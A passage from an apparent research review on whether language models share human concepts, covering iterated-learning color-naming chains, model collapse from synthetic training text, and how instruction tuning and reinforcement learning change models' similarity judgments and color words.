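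If this applies to language models, the end of a chain reveals a bias that is hard to observe directly. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) ran chains of this kind with GPT-4, for example to find its prior assumptions about how long men live. They put each answer into the next prompt, so GPT-4 learned only from the prompt and its weights did not change. They had to assume that a model learns from a prompt roughly as a Bayesian learner would.

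The result also depends on how learners choose a language. In the example above, a learner who hears B's signal gives B a probability of 0.69, so a learner who always picks the most likely language will pick B. If all learners choose this way, each language is passed on correctly 90% of the time, and the chain settles at 0.5 for any prior between 0.5 and 0.9. Such learners can also exaggerate a bias. If the prior for A is 0.6 and speakers produce the right signal only 55% of the time, every learner picks A. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* makes the general point that passing a language on can turn weak biases into nearly universal features. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains* (2025) proposes a way to tell whether a model samples its answers or decides deterministically. Until that is known for a given model, the end of its chain does not reliably show how strong its biases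 are.

Griffiths and Kalish stress that a learner's prior includes everything that makes a language easier or harder to learn, such as limited memory and knowledge from other subjects, so it doesn't have to be innate. A language model's prior would therefore include whatever it has learned from human text.

### Chains of people

In *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals*, Xu, Dowman and Griffiths (2013) ran this experiment with people. Each participant saw six example colors for each made-up word, then used the words to label all 330 chips of the World Color Survey. The researchers drew the next participant's examples from these answers. Each chain had 13 participants. Twenty chains began with random labels, four for each vocabulary size from two to six words.

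The random labels quickly developed into orderly categories. *The Cultural Evolution of Structured Languages in an Open‐Ended, Continuous World* reports that the chains with three words came to divide colors into dark, light and red, as many languages with three color words do. From the fourth participant onwards, the invented vocabularies were about as similar to the surveyed languages as those languages are to one another. Shifting the final categories around the color circle made the match worse, so it depended on where people had placed the borders between colors as well as on how orderly the categories were.

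All the participants spoke English, so they may have applied English categories under new names. To check this, the researchers asked nine other English speakers to label the chips with six English words, such as "red" and "blue". Their answers resembled one another much more than they resembled the chains' final vocabularies. Xu and colleagues accept that this does not rule out a weaker influence of English. Ruling that out would require chains of people who speak many different languages. A later analysis, *Iterated language learning is shaped by a drive for optimizing lossy compression* (Imel, Culbertson and colleagues, 2025), found that the human chains also moved close to the information bottleneck's curve.

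### Models naming colors in English

Before running chains of models, Imel and Zaslavsky tested whether 39 models could name the 330 chips in English. The models ranged from GPT-2, released in 2019, to Gemini 2.0 and Gemma 3, from around the start of 2025. The prompt gave each color's amounts of red, green and blue as three numbers between 0 and 1, with no explanation of what the numbers meant. The model had to choose one of 14 color words.

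Most models matched English speakers' color categories poorly. Many base models and some small instruction-tuned ones had no coherent color categories. Larger instruction-tuned models generally did better, though Llama 3.3 70B still differed noticeably from English speakers. Gemini 2.0 and Gemma 3 27B came closest. A few models that failed to match English had categories more like those of another language in the survey. For example, the instruction-tuned Olmo 2 32B's categories resembled those of Mayoruna.

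A model may do badly on this test because it does not understand the numbers, even if it knows how people use color words. So the researchers also showed colored squares to the models that accept images. This helped the smaller models but not the larger ones, some of which did worse.

They also gave the four best models the colors' CIELAB coordinates. All four did much worse, and their categories became noisy. CIELAB distances reflect human vision, so a learner that relies only on distances should find human categories more easily with them. The models probably did worse because people rarely write colors in CIELAB, while red, green and blue values are common in code and on web pages. Marjieh and colleagues had found the same weakness in earlier models.

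Across saved versions of the base model Olmo 2 32B, agreement with English speakers on color names rose only slightly during the first stage of training, on up to 6 trillion tokens. It then jumped within the first 1,000 steps of a second stage, which used a smaller, selected set of texts. Imel and Zaslavsky link the jump to the set's examples of instructions and answers. But the set also contained academic and other high-quality text, so the instructions may not have been the cause. For this test, the researchers added "rgb" to the prompt, since identifying the numbers could improve the model's answers.

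### Models learning invented words

Imel and Zaslavsky ran the chains with instruction-tuned versions of the four models that had named colors best: Gemini 2.0, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They copied the human experiment closely, starting the chains with two to six words from the same random examples. They added chains with 14 words.

Each example was three numbers called "features" and a made-up label such as "Tovo" or "Feglu". The prompt did not mention color. After reading the examples, the model labeled all 330 chips one at a time, and a random selection of its answers became the examples for the next generation. Every learner in a chain was the same model, so they all had the same prior, as the theory requires. Each prompt also included the model's ten most recent answers, because chains without them more often ended with the same word for every chip.

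On average, all four models' vocabularies became more efficient and more similar to those of human languages. They came close to the curve after about four generations, roughly as fast as people's did. Only Gemini's final vocabularies covered the range of complexity found in human languages and in the human chains. Gemini's were also more efficient, and closer to the surveyed languages, than the vocabularies people produced. The other three models ended with simpler vocabularies.

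Moving towards the curve is less impressive when a vocabulary is also losing words, because a vocabulary with one word has no complexity and no accuracy, which places it exactly on the curve. The researchers also ran 20 chains with four smaller models, and 19 ended with a single word. Those vocabularies are perfectly efficient by this measure but useless for communication. The three larger open models kept distinct categories in many chains, so their results are better evidence than those of the smaller models, but Gemini's are much stronger evidence because its vocabularies remained complex.

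Imel and Zaslavsky suggest that Gemini did better because it learns more effectively from long prompts. A chain with 14 words requires the model to use 84 examples at once. When asked to repeat the labels of examples in the prompt, all four models were right about 80% of the time or more with up to six words. With 14 words, only Gemini sometimes reached that level. A chain's loss of complexity may therefore reflect a failure to use the examples rather than a preference for simple vocabularies.

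### Could the models recognize the colors?

The "features" were ordinary red, green and blue values. A model that recognized them could have copied the color categories it learned from human text and given them new names, with "Tovo" standing for something like "red". Imel and Zaslavsky argue that the models were not merely imitating patterns in their training data, and several of their results are relevant to that claim.

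The researchers ran a rotation test like the one for people, shifting each final vocabulary around the color circle. For chains with 14 words only, they also compared the models with a simple program that gives each color the label of the nearest example, using only the distances between red, green and blue values.

| | People | Gemini 2.0 | The three open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final vocabularies' complexity | Within the range of human languages | Within the range of human languages | At the low end of the range |
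| Match to human languages after rotation | Worse | Worse | Inconclusive |
| Match to human languages compared with the simple program | Not tested | Better | Worse |

The borders of Gemini's categories matched those in human languages, which a preference for giving nearby colors the same label would not explain. But neither test distinguishes a shared learning bias from recognition. A model that recognized the colors and used human categories would also match the human borders and beat a program with no information about color. The comparison with the program is unfair to the open models, which could not reliably use that many examples.

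Recognition is harder to rule out because Imel and Zaslavsky chose these four models for being good at naming colors from the same kind of numbers. The smaller models, which were worse at naming, also failed in the chains. Perhaps knowing what the numbers mean keeps a chain from collapsing, though small models are also worse at learning from prompts in general. But Olmo named colors better when the prompt said that the numbers were RGB values, and not just that they were a color. If other models also need such help, they may not have recognized numbers described only as "features".

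The researchers also tried Shepard circles, which each have a single spoke and differ in size and in the angle of the spoke. Eight sizes and eight angles give 64 circles. People have no everyday words for groups of these circles, so a model has no familiar categories to copy. They tested only Gemini, with four made-up words.

Gemini had difficulty with the task when the researchers described each circle with two numbers. They suggest this is because no text online connects such numbers with anything people see. If so, Gemini's success with colors probably depended on text that connects red, green and blue values with what people see, which would support the suspicion that it relied on recognition.

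When Gemini saw pictures of the circles instead, its categories became more compact over the generations and depended on both size and angle. This is some evidence of a general tendency to form orderly categories, which copying color words cannot explain. But the study shows only four of these chains and does not compare them with human chains or measure their efficiency. Many learners, including the simple program that labels each item like its nearest neighbor, would also form compact categories. These results therefore do not show that Gemini shares the more specific biases behind human color words.

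The chains rule out the simplest form of copying, in which a model repeats a label it has seen people use for a color. A model could still have copied the categories themselves, because whatever it learned from human text is part of its prior. The human chains have a similar problem, since every participant already spoke English, but people at least saw the colors, while the models had only numbers. Gemini, the only model with clearly human-like borders, had also learned from images, so we can learn little from these results about what text alone can provide.

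Reversing the order of the three numbers would be a more direct test. It leaves the distances between colors unchanged, so a model that relied only on distances should form the same categories. A model that recognized RGB values would mistake red chips for blue ones, and its category borders would move.

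## Training on text that models wrote

In the color chains, each model learned from a prompt, and its weights stayed the same. Developers also train models on text that other models wrote, which changes the weights and could change how a model groups things. If models get human groupings by copying human writing, those groupings might fade as models write more of the training text.

### How much training text is synthetic

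Synthetic text is text that a model wrote. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, say that it makes up the bulk of the training data for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. They generated about 400 billion tokens of it, in 50 kinds of dataset. Phi-4 trained on about 10 trillion tokens in total, counting repeats, so it must have gone through much of the synthetic text many times.

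Human writing still lies behind this text. The developers began with excerpts from web pages, books and code, and had a model rewrite them as exercises, discussions and reasoning problems. A passage about robins might become a quiz about robins, and the model that wrote the quiz had presumably learned about birds from people. Human groupings could therefore reach Phi-4 through the original passages and through the model that rewrote them. (Models can also pass on traits through text that seems unrelated to those traits, as a later section describes.)

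Synthetic text has become more common since then. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a shift from human-written to synthetic examples in instruction tuning. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) cites a 2026 guide on generating trillions of synthetic tokens. Neither gives a figure for the leading models of December 2026.

Synthetic text also differs from human text on average. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found that models' answers were longer than people's but less varied. As the amount of text grew, new words appeared much more slowly in the models' writing.

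### Model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known warning about synthetic text. It describes "model collapse", the degradation that occurs when each generation of models learns from the previous generation's output. Early on, models lose information about rare events. Later, their output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data.

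Chance alone can cause the early losses. Suppose a model reproduces word frequencies perfectly and writes 1,000 words for the next model to learn from. A word that makes up one in 1,000 words has a 37% chance of not appearing at all. For a word that makes up one in 100, the chance is about 0.004%. If the next model learns only from this text, a missing word never comes back. After enough generations, a single word remains. Which one is random, though common words are more likely to survive. The chains in the previous section instead settle at the learners' prior. Real models have biases and finite samples, so both processes should affect them.

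Shumailov and colleagues trained OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia text, then trained each later generation only on text generated by the one before. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On real text, the first model's perplexity was 34, and later generations' was 20 to 28 points higher. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in each generation's training data, the models got only slightly worse. The models generated text by searching for highly probable continuations, which probably made it less varied than ordinary sampling would have.

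Developers do not normally throw away human text when they add synthetic text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing the old data with adding to it, using small models of 9 to 125 million parameters trained on simple children's stories. The models got steadily worse at predicting the original stories when model-written stories replaced the old ones in each generation, but not when the new stories were added to the old ones.

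They also analyzed a simpler case, in which each generation fits a straight-line formula to data from the one before. If new data replace the old, every generation adds the same amount of error. If data accumulate, generation i adds at most about 1/i² as much error as the first, because each generation's new data are a smaller share of the total. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the total error stays below about 1.65 times the first generation's. The table shows roughly how the error grows, counting the first generation's error as 1.

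| Generations | Replace the data | Replace with ever larger synthetic sets | Add to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

The middle column shows that having more data is not enough. The error stays bounded only if the original data remain.

This reply is reassuring about average error, but less so about human groupings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" stories, so the experiment did not test whether anything specific to human writing survives. In a similar experiment with pictures of faces, when data was added, the models preserved major differences such as gender but no longer produced details such as glasses. A language model could likewise predict text well on average while losing some of the finer distinctions people make.

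Researchers also mean different things by "collapse". *Position* (2025) counts eight definitions, some of which conflict. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training data grow. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result, because a model can stop improving without getting worse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) shows mathematically that a model trained only on synthetic data need not collapse if the data come from a stable source. Phi-4 is closer to this case than to a long chain, because its developers drew on existing models and kept using human text.

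### Ten generations of retraining

Most of this research measures how much a model loses, with little on which parts of language it loses first. Smith, Kirby and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural evolution can help to interpret AI model collapse*, a letter to *Nature*, proposed drawing on research into how human languages change as people pass them on. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested predictions from that research on two 2023 models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B.

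The researchers started with 50,000 passages from a public text collection and trained a model on them. In each of ten generations, the latest model wrote 50,000 new passages, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original base model on all or some of them. They kept all the passages in one condition, a random 70% in another, and the 70% that scored best on quality tests in a third. They ran every condition five times.

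Rare forms disappeared first. The researchers tracked 50 grammatical constructions, from simple sentences such as "the dog chased the cat" to rarer ones such as "it was the dog that chased the cat". They measured variety with entropy, which is high when a text uses many constructions evenly. In Llama 2 without a filter, the rarest quarter of constructions kept 32% of their original entropy after ten generations, while the most common quarter kept 88%. The program that identified constructions was less reliable for rare ones, but the researchers calculate that correcting for this would raise the 32% only to about 39%.

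Verbs became more regular. "Wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third generation, while "went" lasted until about the tenth, when the models also wrote "goed". The trend appeared in all three languages tested:

| Share of regular forms | English | German | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Starting text | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Generation 10, no filter | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
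| Generation 10, quality filter | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.79 |

People also tend to make a language more regular when they learn it and pass it on, and rare forms usually change first. Guo and colleagues took a curve from earlier research on people that relates regularization to frequency, and found that it accounted for 94% of the variation in the models' losses. The fit may reflect a shared cause, but chance also removes rare forms before common ones, and two smooth curves that rise with frequency can match closely for different reasons. The researchers did not run a chain of people alongside the models.

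Constructions whose use depends on context, such as rhetorical questions, disappeared earlier than basic sentence patterns. Guo and colleagues connect this to models being better at grammar than at using language appropriately. But the constructions that disappeared first were also rare, so frequency could explain much of the order.

### When form stops matching meaning

The most distinctive prediction concerned how systematically form reflects meaning. In a systematic language, sentences with similar roles tend to have similar grammatical patterns. For example, "Ana sent a letter to Ben" and "The nurse handed a form to the patient" share the same roles (a giver, a thing and a receiver) and the same pattern. For many pairs of sentences, Guo and colleagues measured how much the roles differed and how much the patterns differed. The rank correlation between the two differences was 0.43 in human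 text.

| Llama 2 | Start | Generation 3 | Generation 5 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Random filter | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Quality filter | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

Without a filter, the match between form and meaning rose to 0.47 and then fell to 0.31. For Mistral, it rose to 0.48 and then fell to 0.34. One explanation, from theories of language change, is that learners reproduce regular patterns more reliably than exceptions, so a language at first becomes more systematic as they pass it on. But if the language only has to be easy to learn, it keeps getting simpler and loses distinctions that carry meaning.

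The score may have risen early on because the models cleaned up messy starting text. To test this, Guo and colleagues started another chain with artificial text from a perfectly regular grammar. The score still rose, from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33, and they conclude that this rules out the cleaning explanation. But a rise of 0.02 is small, given that the five unfiltered runs from ordinary text ranged from 0.29 to 0.33 at generation 10. Cleaning may therefore account for much of the larger rise from ordinary text. The later fall is much clearer, and it occurred from both starting points.

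### A filter that works like a listener

Removing 30% of the passages at random made almost no difference, so the quality filter did not work merely by reducing the amount of text. Another model, Llama 2 13B, scored every passage on three tests: answering questions from the passage, checking whether the passage's statements were consistent, and summarizing it without losing the meaning. All three test whether a reader can get information from the text.

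Conversation puts a similar pressure on human language. Someone who uses one word for "letter" and "form" has less to learn, but listeners will bring the wrong one. Speakers therefore have a reason to keep the distinction, and the next generation hears it. Guo and colleagues cite experiments by Kirby and others in which people passed on artificial languages. The languages lost their distinctions when people only had to learn them, but became systematic when people also used them to communicate. The color chains likewise had no penalty for losing distinctions, and many of the small models ended up using the same word for every color.

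The filter has this effect without changing how any model learns. Suppose one passage makes clear who gave the letter to whom, and another leaves this unclear. A question about who received the letter has a clear answer only in the first passage, so the filter is more likely to keep that passage for training the next generation, while a random filter is equally likely to keep either.

Such a filter preserves what is useful to a reader, which sometimes differs from what people write. "Wringed" is as easy to understand as "wrung", and English verbs ended up more regular than in human text even with the quality filter. The match between form and meaning also ended up higher than in human text, at 0.48 compared with 0.43. By the same reasoning, a filter might preserve the distinction between green and blue but let the border move from where English speakers put it, because a slightly different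 border would serve readers almost as well.

The comparison with conversation has limits because the scoring model selected passages as a reader and never replied to the writer. It had also learned from human text, and may have favored passages partly because they resembled human writing. Repeating the test with Flan-T5-XL, a model from a different family, gave nearly the same result (0.47). That makes a bias towards Llama's own style unlikely, but Flan-T5 had also learned from human text.

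### Limits of the experiment

Every generation began with the same base model, already trained on a large amount of human text. Reusing this model isolates the effect of the new training data, but it also restores much of what the previous generation had lost. A chain in which each model learned only from its predecessor's text might lose more. The models are three years old, and the researchers tested constructions and the match between form and meaning only in English.

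A technical error can also make text collapse faster. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, examined the random numbers that programs use to choose each word. If every passage in a batch uses the same random numbers, the same words get an advantage at the same positions, and the advantage grows if the next generation uses those numbers again. With reused numbers, the share of four-word sequences that were unique in one small model's text fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations. Changing the numbers between generations kept it at 0.95. When Liu and Han gave every passage its own random numbers, five of eight models changed slowly, while three became incoherent.

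This error probably does not explain Guo and colleagues' results. In Liu and Han's experiments, the fast collapse did not occur at a temperature of 0.7. (Temperature controls how likely the model is to pick improbable words, and a temperature of 1 leaves its probabilities unchanged.) Guo and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with the greatest loss of variety at 0.5, the lowest temperature they tried.

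The most important limit of these measures is that they concern linguistic form. Even "meaning" in the second table refers only to a sentence's pattern of roles. A model could stop producing rhetorical questions and still rate robins as more similar to sparrows than to trout.

### What is known about concepts

A few results on concepts come from models trained with a lot of synthetic text. Shani and colleagues included four Phi models when they compared embeddings with people's typicality ratings. Microsoft emphasized synthetic data throughout the Phi series. The table gives the range of correlations across the three sets of ratings.

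| Model | Input embeddings | Layer that best recovers categories |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-1 | 0.05 to 0.07 | −0.03 to 0.22 |
| Phi-1.5 | −0.09 to 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.16 |
| Phi-2 | −0.06 to 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.33 |
| Phi-4 | 0.08 to 0.10 | 0.01 to 0.13 |
| GPT-2 Medium | −0.03 to 0.06 | −0.03 to 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 to 0.24 | 0.03 to 0.14 |

The Phi models' input embeddings match human typicality poorly, and worse than Gemma's, but these results can't show whether training on synthetic text weakens agreement with people. GPT-2 Medium does no better than the Phi models, and it dates from 2019, when there was little synthetic text to learn from. At the layer that best recovers categories, Phi-2 has the highest single correlation in the table, though on a set of only 48 items. The models also differ in size, design and the subject matter of their training text, and this method works badly for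 most models that predict the next word.

In a larger comparison, *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave 77 open models a triplet task with 128 everyday objects and looked for features that predict agreement with people. The features included each model's design and size, the amount of training text and whether the model had learned from images. The comparison could also have included the share of synthetic text, but it did not.

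No published study appears to have measured how similarity between concepts changes when successive models learn from one another's text, though the tools exist. Studdiford and colleagues collected 35,000 answers from each model to map its similarities, and researchers could do the same for each generation in a chain of models like Guo and colleagues'. Word associations could also reveal the loss of rarer connections. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) found that current models already vary considerably in how well they capture the diversity of people's associations.

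Such a chain would also help distinguish between explanations of why models agree with people. If the agreement depends on copying, groupings that are natural only relative to people, such as the Russian border between *siniy* and *goluboy*, should drift once human text stops reinforcing them. If the world's structure keeps groupings in place, the division between birds and fish should outlast that border. Researchers would need to train each generation from scratch, because a base model already trained on Russian text would keep reintroducing the border.

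## Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

Rewarding a model for correct sums during post-training neither encourages nor discourages it from treating robins as more similar to sparrows than to trout. Two large comparisons of base and post-trained models seem to disagree about how post-training affects such similarities.

### Similarity between objects

Studdiford and colleagues asked each of their 77 open models questions such as whether a banjo is more like a guitar or a lawnmower. From each model's 35,000 answers, a program built a map of the 128 objects in 30 dimensions, placing objects closer together the more often the model had judged them alike. The human map came from the 4.7 million odd-one-out choices in the THINGS database. The researchers rotated, resized and shifted each model's map to fit the human one as closely as possible, then calculated

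R² = 1 − Σ ‖h<sub>i</sub> − m<sub>i</sub>‖² / Σ ‖h<sub>i</sub> − h̄‖²

Here h<sub>i</sub> is the position of object i on the human map, m<sub>i</sub> is its position on the fitted model map, and h̄ is the center of the human map. The score is 1 if the maps match exactly and 0 if the model's map does no better than placing every object at the center.

Instruction-tuned models matched people better than base models did. Larger models and those trained on more text also tended to score higher, so the researchers used a regression to separate the effects. With the other features held equal, instruction tuning was associated with a score about 0.13 higher, the largest effect of any feature they tested. On 213 emotion words, such as "dread" and "love", the effect was about 0.24. Training on images made no difference when considered alone and was associated with a slightly lower score in the regression,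 but few of the models were trained on images.

Four of the models have saved versions from several stages of post-training. In the table, preference tuning means training on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely. The last column is for reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check.

| Model | Base | Instruction tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
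| Instella 3B | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.37 | Not available |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| OLMo 13B | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

All four models ended closer to people than they began. Reinforcement learning raised Llama's score, barely changed the larger OLMo's, and undid about two-thirds of the smaller OLMo's earlier gain. Studdiford and colleagues call the effect of reinforcement learning muted. The comparison covers only three models and has no error margins, so the effect could also be real but differ between models.

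General ability does not fully explain which models score well. GPT-5.4 scored lower than some open models that do much worse than it on a standard reasoning test. FastText scored notably high, though it is far smaller than any of the language models.

FastText's result also makes it less clear what instruction tuning changed. FastText can't answer questions, so the researchers used its embeddings directly. If basic patterns of word use reflect many of the similarities people see between objects, base models have probably learned these similarities too, and their lower scores may come from the way the researchers tested them. The prompt told each model to reply with only the name of an object. A base model only continues text, so it may write something else or favor whichever object comes first, even if it has learned that banjos are like guitars. Across the models, agreement with people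 correlated almost as highly with a test of following instructions (0.68) as with a test of general knowledge (0.71).

Instruction tuning may therefore have made models better at reporting similarities they had already learned. The same could be true of Olmo 2, whose color naming became much more like that of English speakers once its training text included instructions and answers. Studdiford and colleagues conclude that post-training brings models' representations closer to people's, but they worked from answers so that people and models could take the same test. Answers alone can't separate a change in what a model has learned from a change in how well it responds. Cacioli's study of numbers looked inside a base model and its instruction-tuned version, and found the jump between two-digit and three-digit numbers about equally large in both.

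### Predicting what people choose

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested models on a much wider range of behavior. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and 25.9 million responses. The experiments cover subjects including gambling, memory, moral dilemmas and word meaning. Each transcript contains the instructions, what the participant saw, and every answer they gave.

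Given a transcript up to one of the person's answers, a model assigns a probability p to that answer. The score is the average of −log p, so a lower score means better prediction.

In almost every comparison, across the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, the post-trained model predicted people worse than its base model did. The effect size, which is the average difference between two sets of scores divided by their typical spread, was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to accept images. These losses are slight, since psychologists usually call even 0.2 a small effect.

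It has also grown in the Qwen family:

| Generation | Loss from instruction tuning |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

Over the same generations, the base models became better at predicting people. The wider gap may therefore mean only that the newest assistants have lost more of what their base models learned, not that they predict people worse than older assistants did.

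One possible reason for the loss is that post-trained models give less varied answers. Suppose 70% of people say an emerald is more like a sapphire than like a lime, and 30% say the opposite. Three imaginary models would score as follows.

| Model's probability for the sapphire | Average of −log p | Human answers that match the model's favorite |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.61 | 70% |
| 95% | 0.93 | 70% |
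| 40% | 0.79 | 30% |

The model that gives the sapphire 95% scores badly because it is overconfident, but its most probable answer is the same as that of the model that gives it 70%. If post-training only made models more confident, their most probable answers would match people's as often as before. Binz and colleagues checked this on the experiments in which people chose from a fixed set of options, and found that post-trained models' most probable answers matched people's less often than base models' did. Overconfidence may account for part of the drop in score, but post-training also changed which answers the models rated most probable.

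The prompt format does not explain the loss either. The main results come from plain transcripts, without the special markers that separate turns in a chat. Instruction-tuned models are trained with those markers, but adding them made the models' predictions worse.

Post-training reduced the match with human behavior most in experiments on reasoning and language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models reproduce people's shortcuts and mistakes because human text is full of them, and that training for correct answers then removes them. Their language experiments include judgments of how similar words are in meaning, word associations, judgments of grammar, and decisions about whether a string of letters is a word. They report only the average for each field, so the effect on similarity judgments is unknown.

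Further training can also make a model better at predicting people, so the direction of the change evidently depends on what the training rewards. Centaur, which an earlier project had trained on human choices from part of the collection, predicted people better than its base model did, even on tasks outside its training. The improvement was 0.28, about twice the usual loss.

### How both results can be true

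A map built from thousands of people's choices averages out individual quirks, slips and changes of mind, but these all remain in the individual responses that Psych-201 uses for scoring. A model that always gave the most popular answer would match the map well but predict individual responses badly. Greater certainty can improve one score and worsen the other. In the table above, the model that gives the sapphire 95% makes worse predictions than the one that gives it 70%, but it would answer triplet questions more consistently, which would make its map cleaner.

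The two studies also cover different topics, since most of Psych-201 has nothing to do with similarity. If reasoning training stops a model from making a common mistake about probabilities, the model will predict people's responses less accurately in an experiment on that mistake, without necessarily changing the similarity it assigns to banjos and guitars.

Each test also suits a different kind of model. A triplet question is an instruction, and instruction tuning trains a model to follow instructions. Predicting the next answer in a transcript means continuing text, which is all a base model does. The transcripts also include the same person's earlier answers, and base models may be better at using them. Studdiford and colleagues asked every question separately, so their models had no earlier answers to use.

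Most plausibly, instruction tuning helps a model report the similarities most people share, while post-training as a whole makes it a poorer guide to the variety and errors of individual people. Neither study shows that post-training rearranged the model's concepts. A fair test would give base models several answered triplets to demonstrate the format, then compare them with their instruction-tuned versions. If the base models did as well, instruction tuning would mainly have changed how well the models report similarities.

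### Why a reward may leave groupings in place

There is a mathematical reason to expect reinforcement learning to disturb groupings less than one might fear. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the model strays from the one it started as. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, write the quantity that training tries to maximize as

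average of r(y)/c − D(π ‖ π<sub>0</sub>)

Here r(y) is the reward for an output y, and D measures how far the trained model's probabilities π have moved from the original model's, π<sub>0</sub>. The constant c sets how much the penalty counts. The probabilities that maximize this quantity are proportional to

π<sub>0</sub>(y) · exp(r(y)/c)

so training multiplies the probability of every output by a factor that depends only on its reward, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and c is 0.25. Each correct output then gains a factor of about 55.

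| Output | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution in ordinary words | 9% | 77% |
| Correct solution in odd words | 1% | 9% |
| Wrong solution | 90% | 14% |

The model is now usually right, but ordinary wording is still nine times as common as odd wording among its correct solutions. Likewise, training would change the model's original preference between two ways of sorting colors only if one led to more reward.

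Clay and colleagues also showed how much the outcome depends on the original model. They rewarded models for producing a particular line from a film and gave no credit for near misses. Qwen2 7B, which initially produced the line about 3.5% of the time, eventually learned to do so reliably, but Qwen3 1.7B, which started at about 0.5%, never did. Reinforcement learning can teach behavior that the original model almost never shows if the reward gives partial credit for getting close. A program that checks only final answers gives no partial credit, so it mostly strengthens what the model already does.

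However, the formula describes an ideal end point, which real training may not reach. All of a model's outputs depend on the same weights, so changing one kind of output can change others that the reward doesn't apply to. The next section describes how training on a narrow task can have surprisingly broad effects. Clay and colleagues report that random rewards over a wide range of prompts made a model's output more random and its abilities worse. Developers can also weaken the penalty, or reward the use of words directly.

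### Color words learned for a reward

*Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context* (Zhang, Ürker and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens to color words when learners are rewarded for communicating with them. The learners were small neural networks, not language models, and received colors as positions in CIELAB, a color space based on human vision. They first learned English color words from about 12,400 examples of people naming a color so that a partner could pick it out from two others. Pairs of networks then played the same game. A speaker named the target color with one word, a listener chose one of three colors, and both received a reward if the listener chose correctly.

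The game raised listeners' accuracy from 86–87% to 92–94%, but it also changed what the words meant. People's color categories tend to be convex, which means that if two shades are green, the shades between them are green too. After the game, the networks' "green" could cover scattered patches of color, with shades between them that had other names. Like "grue", such a word groups things that people would not, though across colors rather than dates.

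To measure this, the researchers drew the smallest convex region containing all of a word's colors and calculated what fraction of that region the word covers. A score of 1 means the category has no gaps. They also measured how far each word's typical color had moved from the human one in CIELAB, where black and white are 100 units apart.

| Training | Convexity | Distance from typical human colors | Words used |
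|---|---|---|---|
| Human examples only | 0.60 | 10 | 14 |
| Game with one listener | 0.24 | 40 | 32 |
| One listener, much more practice on rare words | 0.20 | 27 | 43 |
| Game with 30 listeners | 0.31 | 49 | 22 |
| 30 listeners, some more practice on rare words | 0.37 | 38 | 30 |
| People | 0.32 | | 49 |

Zhang and colleagues think a speaker and a single listener develop conventions that only they share. If "green" also comes to mean a certain pink, the pair can still communicate just as well, as long as the green and the pink seldom appear together. The convention fails with a listener who never learned it. In the version with 30 listeners, the speaker was paired with a new one in every round of training, and convexity rose.

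For the extra practice, the researchers repeated the examples of rare color words before the game began. This kept more words in use and kept their meanings closer to the human ones. The researchers consider 30 listeners with a moderate amount of practice the best overall balance.

Convexity alone is a poor guide to whether the categories are human. The networks scored 0.60 before the game, almost twice as high as people, whose choices are messy and depend on which other colors are present. By this measure, the game with one listener brought the networks closer to people. The distance from human colors is a better guide. With 30 listeners, the words formed more regular regions but moved even further from the human colors. Only the human examples tied the words to human colors, and in the combination that the researchers favor, the distance still roughly tripled during the game, from 12 to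 38.

In the earlier communication experiment, a filter that kept useful passages helped preserve distinctions when models learned from one another's text, but the model that judged the passages never changed. Here the listener learned along with the speaker, so the two could succeed without keeping the human meanings. People who rate a chatbot's answers do not learn its private meanings in this way, so using a word too far from its ordinary sense should lower the model's reward.

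### Reasoning that switches languages

If the reward depends only on the final answer, the reasoning that a model writes beforehand does not have to make sense to anyone else. This resembles a game in which the same network is both the speaker and the only listener.

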